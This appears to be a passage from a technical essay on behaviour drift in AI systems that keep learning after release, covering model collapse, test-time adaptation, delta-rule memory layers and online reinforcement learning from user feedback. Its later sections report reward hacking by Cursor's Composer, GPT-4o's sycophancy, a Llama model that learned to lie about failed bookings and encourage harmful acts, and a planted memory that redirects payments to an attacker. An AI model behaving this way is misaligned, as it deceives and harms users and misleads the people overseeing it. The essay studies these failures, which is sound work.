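In the running example, suppose each new version of the assistant sets its average answer length from a sample of 100 answers by the previous version, and that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. The target is then the old estimate plus sampling noise. This is the borderline case s = 1, in which nothing pulls the estimate back. After 100 versions, the average has typically moved by about 100 words. If each version also copies the measured variance of its sample, the variance shrinks by about 1% per version, so it falls by nearly two-thirds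 over 100 versions.

Adding real data restores the pull toward what people want. If a tenth of each training set comes from people, s falls to 0.9 and the average typically stays within about 23 words of what they want. This agrees with *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which associates collapse with too little natural data. It also agrees with a proof described in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), in which stability depends on a high enough share of real data.

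But a fixed share of real data isn't always necessary. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating all the data so far, instead of replacing the training set in each round, kept the damage bounded. If the assistant accumulates its data, the kth round of generated data moves the average by only 1/(k + 1) of that round's sampling error. The typical total error never exceeds 13 words, even though the share of real data tends to zero.

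Accumulation works because the gain shrinks, but this also makes it slow to adapt to change, as with plain RLS. Suppose people's wishes change after many rounds, and a tenth of each new batch comes from people. An assistant that replaces its data closes half the gap to the new wishes in seven rounds, while one that accumulates data needs about a thousand times as many rounds as it had already completed.

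## Neural networks that adapt while in use

A deployed neural network can also train on its own outputs one batch at a time, for instance when an image classifier receives unlabeled images degraded by fog or camera noise. The theorems on recursive least squares don't cover online training of neural networks, even when labels are available.

In a linear model, the squared error forms a bowl over the parameter values, and the speed of learning depends only on the inputs and the gain. In a neural network, it also depends on the current weights. Suppose a network predicts a length as the product of two weights, a and b, and the target is 3. The weights (1, 3) and (−1, −3) both fit exactly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the error is 3 and the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction takes 10 updates to pass 1 if both weights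 start at 0.1, and 19 if both start at 0.01.

The regret bounds for convex losses fail here too, and gradient equilibrium can limit only the average gradient.

Persistent excitation is also unrealistic. Each scalar observation constrains a linear model along one direction in parameter space. A model with as many parameters as the rank-32 adapter would therefore need a window of at least 262,144 observations, and the target could move a long way in that time.

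### Learning without labels

Test-time adaptation has no labels from which to calculate a prediction error, so it uses a substitute. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal by its mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. The simplest method, BN-adapt, recalculates the mean and spread from each incoming batch. TENT, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, also adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient descent, making the predictions more confident by minimising their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each class.

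*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared these methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images in ten classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severities. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and BN-adapt by 12.2. BN-adapt thus achieved more than nine-tenths of TENT's gain without carrying anything over from one batch to the next, so it can't accumulate drift. Both methods did slightly worse than the original model on a few mild kinds of damage, where the original model was already accurate.

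### How errors feed on themselves

With two classes, A and B, let z be the log-odds the model gives to A, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gradient step on the entropy changes z by

η z p(1 − p)

where η is the step size. The change has the same sign as z, so it strengthens whichever class the model already favours. With η = 1, a 60% probability becomes 62% and a 40% probability becomes 38%, whatever the right answer is.

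Suppose the model adjusts only a shift that it adds to the log-odds of class A for every input. Half the inputs belong to A and half to B, and without the shift the model gives the right class a probability of 73% for each input. If the shift starts at zero, the effects of the two halves cancel. If it starts at 0.1, the inputs from A push it up slightly more than those from B push it down, and it grows by about 11% per update. Accuracy stays at 100% for 22 updates, but after the 23rd the model assigns every input to A and accuracy falls to 50%.

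If the model is 90% sure of the right class at the start, the same shift shrinks by about 7% per update. The shift shrinks when confidence is above about 82% and grows when it is below, so this kind of training corrects small biases on easy inputs and amplifies them on hard ones. TENT also adjusts scales, which in this example would raise confidence above that threshold before the shift grew much. The example therefore shows how a collapse can begin, but not when a real network will collapse.

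*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) studied real collapses, in which a classifier ends up predicting only a few classes for all inputs. Its main benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), uses ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, with one kind of image damage gradually fading into another. On the hardest level, ETA, a method that minimises entropy on selected inputs, scored 0.32%, compared with 1.27% for the unadapted model.

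### When to reset, and how much

The obvious remedy for drift is to restore the released weights. RDumb, a 2023 method, does this every 1,000 updates, so the weights can drift only as far as 1,000 updates can move them. But each reset also discards useful learning, and the model can still begin to collapse between resets.

Lim and colleagues' adaptive and selective reset decides from the predictions when to reset and how many layers to restore:

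1. For each batch, it averages the model's raw class scores, converts the result to probabilities and measures how concentrated they are on a few classes.
2. It compares this concentration with a running average, which starts high after each reset to prevent another one immediately.
3. If the concentration exceeds the average, it restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. A larger excess makes it restore more layers.

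The method also applies leakage, pulling weights that mattered for earlier inputs towards a learned anchor, which is an average of their past adapted values. The pull is stronger when the current and released models disagree on more of the batch, so its strength depends on a direct measure of behaviour drift.

The table gives accuracy on CCC, in per cent. ROID is an entropy-based method that already mixes some of the original weights back in.

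| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with adaptive and selective reset | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with adaptive and selective reset | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement on the hard level, but this is a relative gain, from 15.4% to 22.2% accuracy, so the best system still misclassifies nearly four images in five. They also chose the method's settings on a small part of the hard level, which may favour it there, although it led with the same settings on three other benchmarks. On one of these, four severe kinds of damage recurred 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first cycle to 43.0% on the last with the new resets, but only from 35.6% to 35.8% with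 RDumb.

Both parts of the reset rule improved accuracy on the hard level in a test on one set of CCC streams. Accuracy was 21.4% with the full method, 17.2% with resets at fixed intervals, and 16.0% when every reset restored all the layers.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about partial resets, but the results are compatible. Its soft reset moves all the weights only part of the way back, which leaves some damage in every layer, whereas Lim and colleagues restore the damaged layers completely. On the medium level of CCC, soft resets gave 41.7%, and full resets triggered by a jump in the entropy of the predictions gave 44.2%. This evidence against soft resets is weak, because another table in the paper gives them 44.3%.

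Without labels, no detector can determine with certainty whether concentrated predictions come from a collapse or from a real run of similar images. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, since a run of similar images would also bias the updates. Lowering the threshold for resets improved accuracy, but they tested this on only one stream.

### Does every long stream lead to collapse?

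Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse when they ran TENT for 256 batches without a reset. The stream used six kinds of damage at the highest severity, in blocks of 32 batches. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other damage, TENT's accuracy on it had risen from 74.37% to 76.37%. Its accuracy on motion blur rose from 86.52% to 86.67%.

Stream length is one likely reason for the difference. Lim and colleagues' streams ran to about 110,000 batches, more than 400 times as many as the 256 in the shorter test, which was too short for RDumb to reset even once. The choice of method is a less likely reason, because Lim and colleagues note that TENT itself collapses on a longer stream of damaged ImageNet photographs.

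Length alone isn't enough to cause collapse, however. On the easy level of CCC, ETA stayed much more accurate than the unadapted model to the end, while on the hard level it collapsed. The unadapted model's accuracy isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. On the four recurring kinds of damage, the unadapted model scored only 3%, yet ETA reached 31% on the first cycle and 36% on the last. The outcome seems to depend on how accurate the model is after its first adjustments, which would fit the two-class example. On CIFAR-10-C, that accuracy was high from the start.

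Length and difficulty therefore probably both contribute, but the studies also differ in their networks and numbers of classes. Running the CIFAR-10-C stream for 100,000 batches would better separate these explanations. Until someone does, stability over 256 batches is little evidence that a system will remain stable over millions of images.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also fail in the opposite way and stop responding to good feedback, which is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2024 by showing that standard deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn over long sequences of tasks. Their remedy continually reinitialises a small number of little-used units.

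One way a network can lose its ability to learn involves the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero when its input is negative. Its gradient is then also zero. If training pushes the unit's input below zero for every image, its weights stop changing, even if later labels show that they are wrong. This can happen even with a constant step size, whereas plain RLS stops learning because its gain shrinks.

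In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) found that before a network fails on a new task, most directions of useful curvature in the loss vanish and gradient descent becomes ineffective. They preserved plasticity by keeping the network's internal features varied and penalizing large weights.

Large weights can disrupt learning even when they don't affect predictions. In the two-weight example, (1, 3) and (0.1, 30) both give a prediction of 3. With a step size of 0.1, one update removes almost all of a small error at (1, 3), but makes the error about 89 times as large at (0.1, 30). *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) addresses weight growth by scaling weights down to near their initial size.

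Other methods pull each weight towards its initial value, which is also leakage, or keep the network's outputs close to their initial values. *SingularClip* (2026) describes the second approach, which dates from 2022. In this research, "initial" usually means before any training, when the network could still learn easily. Pulling a deployed agent's weights that far back would erase what it has learned. Anchoring the weights to their released values instead limits displacement, but it can preserve only the plasticity that the network had at release.

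### Layers that learn within one input

Some language models contain layers that learn while the model reads a single text, although the trained weights stay fixed. Standard attention keeps a record of every token, or piece of text, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Linear attention instead stores information from all the tokens in a fixed-size matrix S. For each token, the layer calculates a value v, which is the information to store, and a key k, which determines where to store it. The layer retrieves the value for a key as Sᵀk.

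Early versions added each new pair to the matrix, and *FG²-GDN* (2026) warns that such a memory can grow without limit. The delta rule instead writes only the difference between the new value and the one already stored. As *Muir* (2026) notes, this is one step of online gradient descent on the squared retrieval error, so it is LMS with the key as input and the value as feedback signal.

Gated DeltaNet, from 2025, adds a forgetting gate d between 0 and 1. At each token the layer first shrinks the memory and then corrects it:

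R = dₜSₜ₋₁

Sₜ = R + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Rᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The trained network sets d and the step size β, also between 0 and 1, separately for each token. Kimi Delta Attention, also from 2025, gives each row of the memory its own d. The forgetting gate shrinks the stored values themselves towards zero, so it acts as leakage, whereas the forgetting factor in RLS only reduces the weight of old evidence. For example, with β = 0.5 and d = 0.99, if a text gives a preferred length of 3 twice, the stored length rises from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.24. After 100 tokens about unrelated matters, it has shrunk to 0.82.

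### Why the memory stays bounded

Suppose every key has length 1, no value is longer than V, and the gate never exceeds some ρ below 1. The update is equivalent to

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)dₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The matrix in brackets multiplies whatever lies along the key by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, so it can't enlarge the memory. The gate shrinks the memory to at most ρ times its size, and the new term adds at most V. Measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared entries gives

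‖Sₜ‖ ≤ ρ‖Sₜ₋₁‖ + V

If the memory starts empty, its size therefore never exceeds V(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = V/(1 − ρ), which is 100V for ρ = 0.99. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for a related layer.

Working with squares gives a much tighter limit. Multiplying out the update shows that the correction raises the squared size of the memory by at most βV²/(2 − β), which is never more than V². So

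‖Sₜ‖² ≤ ρ²‖Sₜ₋₁‖² + V²

and the size stays below V/√(1 − ρ²), or 7.1V for ρ = 0.99. Writing to 128 perpendicular keys in turn, with β = 1, brings it to 6.8V, so there is little room for improvement.

Long texts need gates close to 1. To keep half of a stored value for 100,000 tokens, d must be about 0.999993, which raises the tighter limit to about 270V. If the gate can equal 1, the same argument limits the size to V√T after T tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) describes how delta-rule memories can settle at a bounded average size even without a gate. Its proof for a related rule requires random inputs that cover every direction, a condition much like persistent excitation.

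None of these limits ensures that the stored values are correct, but an error in the memory normally lasts only as long as the request. *STEPQuant* (2026) explains that the system keeps a separate memory for each active request, so a new request starts with a fresh memory unless the developer carries the old one over.

### Released models, and an unstable variant

Several large released models use these layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of standard attention, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports roughly the same ratio for the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Kimi (2026) states that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that accepts up to a million tokens, is built on Kimi Delta Attention.

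A seemingly small change can remove the guarantee. Gated DeltaNet-2 (2026) replaces the single β with separate gates for erasing and writing. Its erase gate b has one entry per key coordinate, so the matrix in brackets becomes I − k(b ⊙ k)ᵀ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The layer can now read the old content along one direction and subtract it along another. Zhang and colleagues prove that the memory can grow whenever the two directions differ.

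In their example, two such updates alternate, and the gate d stays at 0.99. The memory grows by 7.8% with every pair of tokens, although nothing new enters it. A memory that starts at size 1 would exceed the range of 32-bit arithmetic after about 2,400 tokens.

Such growth also occurred in training. With sequences of about 65,000 tokens, numerical failures ended three of eight pretraining runs and four of eight post-training runs, although one of those four was a repeat of a run that had succeeded the first time. When Zhang and colleagues replayed one failure, the memory overflowed near token 53,000. It still kept growing when they blocked all writes after the first 64 tokens. The memories of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention did not grow this way on the same text. Another run of Gated DeltaNet-2 finished with a normal loss although an entry in its memory had reached 3 × 10³⁶, so the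 training loss is not a reliable sign of this kind of drift.

Their remedy applies the square root of the erase gate to both copies of the key, so the layer reads and subtracts along the same direction. It also limits additional writes when the memory decays slowly. The memory's size then can't exceed V√(3T/2), even when the gates are arbitrarily close to 1. In 1.6-billion-parameter models made only of such layers, the average score on retrieval tasks with 128,000 tokens rose from 4.8% to 11.6%. In models that also contained standard attention, as the Qwen models do, it rose only from 8.6% to 8.8%.

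## Language agents retrained on live feedback

Users of a language agent constantly react to its work by accepting a suggestion, deleting code it wrote or pressing a thumbs-down button. These reactions can reveal the agent's mistakes, whereas an image classifier that adapts without labels gets no sign of its own. A company can turn the reactions into rewards and train the model on them by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

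### Accepted and rejected suggestions

The company Cursor did this first with Tab, the model in its code editor that predicts a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. It is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

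0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns most by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training method, called policy gradient, estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward. The estimate is valid only if the data come from the version being updated, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it. For Tab, this takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours.

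The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. The reward is also based on acceptance, so these figures don't show whether the code got better.

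### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so a single keystroke can't show whether it did well. In their post of March 2026, Jackson and colleagues describe a longer cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
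3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the new version replaces the live one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

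Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 and reported that agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

It also does not report how far the model has moved from the original release, in weights or in behaviour. A five-hour cycle allows up to 144 releases in 30 days. If the tests miss a loss of 0.1 percentage points each time, the total loss over that period could pass 14 points unless someone also compares the latest version with a much older one.

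### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward.

If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. Tab's reward deliberately lets the model avoid this expected loss by showing nothing, which scores zero. Composer's data filter accidentally allowed the same thing by removing broken calls from the training data, so they weren't penalized. Training therefore can't have reinforced the broken calls directly. More likely, penalties for failed attempts made valid calls less probable on hard tasks, which left more probability for other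 outputs, including broken calls.

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, the same as a failed attempt, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so penalising all of them would have been a mistake. But the reward didn't discourage excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

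The editing rate is a rough measure of behaviour drift because users' requests change too, and vaguer requests would also lead to more questions. Running an old and a new version of the agent on the same saved requests would separate changes in the agent from changes in the requests.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because users want to get their work done and each attempted hack becomes in effect a "bug report". They note that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both cases the flaw was in how Cursor converted reactions into rewards, and the model kept exploiting it until engineers changed the conversion.

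Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor found that a large increase in synthetic tasks made reward hacking more likely, and it used monitoring tools to find cases. Cursor credits the gains in Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods, so live feedback is only one source of the model's improvement.

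### The GPT-4o rollback

A single batch update can also move a model's behaviour in an unwanted direction. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

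OpenAI trained GPT-4o in separate updates rather than continuously. It had released five major updates since May 2024, and the weights stayed fixed between them. For each update, it tested many adjustments separately and then combined them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

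A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agreeable but misleading answer scores −0.2 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, and ratings have a share w of the total reward. The answer then earns

−0.2(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8w − 0.2

Training discourages such answers if w is below 25% and encourages them if it is above. If w starts at 10%, one change that adds 10 percentage points still leaves it below the threshold, but two such changes raise it to 30%, so training then encourages these answers.

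OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests included thumbs ratings, which the update had also added to the reward. If ratings favour agreement, that bias raises both the reward and the test result, so the test can't reveal it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

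OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI had therefore measured approval of the new version, but not the behaviour drift that mattered. Reversing the drift was fairly simple because OpenAI had only one previous version to restore. Updating every five hours could have produced 19 versions over the same four days, and engineers would first have had to work out which one was still sound.

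### What users reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already found more extreme effects with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use if the user wanted encouragement.

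When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved normally with the rest. Even a complete change in behaviour towards those users would move an average over all users by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful examples often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was worse at recognising. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but because no real people took part, they don't measure how often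 that happens in products.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart, which users give to about 0.1% of responses. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different weight on this reward and fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live randomized test with users, a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward raised the frequency of hearts by 9.7% compared with no weight, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

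The larger increase, 28%, is from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 responses. Each version answered at least a million prompts. If each answered exactly a million and the reactions were independent, each percentage increase has a standard error of about 5 points. The 28% increase is then clearly real, while the 9.7% increase is only about two standard errors above zero.

The model's tone became more "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model repeatedly closed with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which probably explains why farewells scored well. A penalty that limited how far the model could move from its starting version didn't prevent this. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction,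 so the tracking error remains unknown.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The training balances the reward against a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to

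original probability × exp(reward / penalty strength)

If an agreeable answer starts with a probability of 10% and earns 0.1 more reward than the alternatives, training with a penalty strength of 0.05 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 45%. The paper's experiments support the predicted direction of change, but its proposed corrections are untested.

Other evidence suggests that preferences are only part of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets and found that preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at different stages of training. Sycophancy was already well established after pre-training and fine-tuning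 on example answers, and later preference training often had little or no effect on it.

These findings make it less certain that ratings caused the change in GPT-4o, since each update combined several kinds of new training. Ratings could still be the cause, because thumbs ratings in a product may be more biased than the preference data used to train open models.

### Learning from the results of tasks

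An agent can also learn from whether its work succeeded. CLaaS, a research system by Fallah and colleagues, does this while the agent stays in use. It stores each conversation with its reward in a buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on random samples from the buffer, and loads the new adapter into the running model.

In their test, an eight-billion-parameter model, the defender, had to obey a set of rules while another model, the attacker, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before the defender had learned anything, this attacker reduced the defender's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The defender then went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. The table gives forgetting as the average fall, in percentage points, from the best score on an earlier block to the final score on that block. All other results are in per cent.

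| Method | Success on future blocks | Forgetting | Final success on all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The last three rows are reinforcement learning methods that update the adapter. SDPO did best, probably in part because it learns from feedback in words as well as a reward. The results are averages over nine runs, and SDPO's lead over the other methods in final success is far larger than the reported uncertainty.

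CLaaS reuses old data, which Cursor tries to avoid. To correct for the data's age, it weights each stored response by how much more or less likely that response has become since it was stored, within set limits. With REINFORCE++, keeping each conversation for up to 25 updates improved the results, but keeping it for up to 50 made training collapse. Keeping conversations too long can therefore ruin the agent's performance as well as slow its response to change.

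Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind. They did not report how far the adapter's weights moved or how the agent behaved on unrelated tasks. Their run of 100 scenarios was also short for an agent meant to learn throughout its deployment.

Dong and colleagues checked unrelated behaviour when they tested Online Experiential Learning, a method that trains a model on its own notes and needs no rewards. Each round trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself that can read the notes. The Indian Express reports that Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5, inserting a hint where the model made a mistake and using the model's response to the hint as the training target.

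The test games were small grid puzzles whose instructions left out the rules. On Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a four-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of the puzzles at first, 18.2% with its notes in context and 21.4% after one round of training. Training on raw transcripts instead of notes gave only 7.8%. On another game, a smaller model reached 31.1% by learning from its own notes, but 22.7% with notes from a larger model. The larger model's notes may have described strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out.

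Dong and colleagues tested for side effects by measuring how well the model followed unrelated instructions. Its score stayed close to the original over two rounds of 20 updates each. When the model instead trained on responses written by the copy with the notes, the score clearly fell. The stable score is encouraging, but the method makes a new frozen copy at the start of each round, so the model trains towards its own recent behaviour and nothing ties it to the released version. A few short rounds can't show how far the model would move over hundreds.

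### Drift in stored memory

An agent's behavior can drift as its notes change, even when its weights are frozen. *Learning on the Job* measured how reliably such an agent keeps what it has learned, using a memory system made by its authors' company. The agent attempted 97 banking tasks four times each. When its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded, an agent that solved a task on one attempt solved it again on the next 88% of the time. If that rate were constant and the attempts independent, the agent would fail at least once in the next three attempts on about a third of the tasks it solved at first.

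The verdicts in this experiment were always correct, whereas users' feedback is sometimes wrong. The design includes some protection against bad notes. The agent can write to memory only after a task ends, and when it knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but not what it should have done. Memory can also lose information without bad feedback. *Learning on the Job* cites work by Zahn and Chana, who found that shortening an agent's accumulated context lost 60% of the facts in it and that rules about behaviour could disappear without warning.

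*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory drift" for a different problem, in which a planted or misleading memory changes what the agent does. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One that looks routine directs the payment details to an attacker, while another looks suspicious but is harmless.

To find the memory responsible, Pan and colleagues replay the task from the same point with one memory neutralised at a time. They record whether the replay changes the next action, prevents an attack, prevents a rule violation or turns failure into success. They run three replays per memory and take the majority result. Replaying is too slow for a deployed agent, so they train a seven-billion-parameter model to predict the replay results before the agent acts. If the predicted risk is high, DriftGuard rewrites the memory to remove the suspect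 instructions and keep the harmless facts.

On the hardest of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of the retrieved memories caused drift. DriftGuard found 55% of these at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the other memories, while the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples, found 40%. Because memories that cause drift are rare, only about one in five of the memories DriftGuard flags at this setting would actually cause it. Rewriting a flagged memory therefore seems wiser than deleting it.

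The replays come closer to measuring behaviour drift than most of the tests on live products, because they compare the agent's actions in the same situation. But they compare the agent with and without one suspect memory, rather than comparing the current agent with the released version. Hundreds of memories could each have too little effect to raise an alarm but together change the agent's behaviour greatly. A developer could detect this by regularly running a fixed set of tasks twice, once with the agent's current memories and once with those it had at release.

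## Limiting how far behaviour can move

Comparing an agent with its released version reveals drift only after it has happened. Limiting each update could prevent drift. Projection and leakage limit how far the parameters move, but in a large neural network that distance is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes.

### From weights to behaviour

The link between weights and behaviour is a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit change in the weights:

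change in output ≤ L × displacement

Each layer of a network can amplify changes in earlier layers, so L can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 50 weights in turn, all equal to 1 at release. If every weight rises to 1.1, the output is 117 times as large. If half the weights rise to 1.1 and half fall to 0.9, the weights have moved the same distance but the output falls by only 22%. L has to hold for the worst direction of change, so it is usually far too large to be useful, even if most directions are harmless.

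Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a similar contrast in language models that store each weight in 4 bits, which rounds it to one of 16 levels. An update may move a weight only within its cell, the range of values that round to the same level. When they moved the weights at random by up to a quarter of the permitted amount, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose only from 11.34 to 11.39. When they took an update from a training run that had diverged and moved every weight back into its cell, the perplexity was 2.1 million. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 150,000.

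### A limit on probabilities

Developers can instead limit the change in the model's outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

where p(y) is the current model's probability of answer y, q(y) is a reference model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on the change in the probability of any event A:

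|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

The event could be "the answer flatters the user" or "the answer contains a false claim". The developers don't need to list such events in advance.

The version of the model from which change is measured matters more than the size of the limit. If each update may move the model by a KL divergence of 0.001 from the previous version, any probability can change by up to about 0.022 per update. After 45 updates, these changes could add up to more than 1, so the limit no longer rules out any change in probability. This bound is only slightly pessimistic, because about 60 such updates are enough to raise the probability of an answer from 1% to 99%. A limit of 0.02 from one fixed version is 20 times as large, but it allows a change of at most 0.1, however many updates follow.

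Even this limit allows large relative changes in rare behaviour. An answer that the reference gives once in a million times could rise to one in 350. The limit is also usually an average over prompts, so all the allowed change could fall on a few users. If it all falls on 2% of prompts, the divergence on those prompts can be 1, which is enough to raise a harmful answer's probability from 10% to 69%.

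Training often uses the KL penalty from the sycophancy example instead of a strict limit. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) writes the penalty's strength as γ. A simple version of this penalty is leakage applied to behaviour because, according to equations in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), it pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their reference value at a rate proportional to the distance.

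A penalty also implies a limit, though often a weak one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts at the reference and never lowers the objective, the penalty can't exceed the gain in reward, so the divergence is at most 1/γ. For γ = 0.05 this limit is 20, but Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2.

### Limits per token

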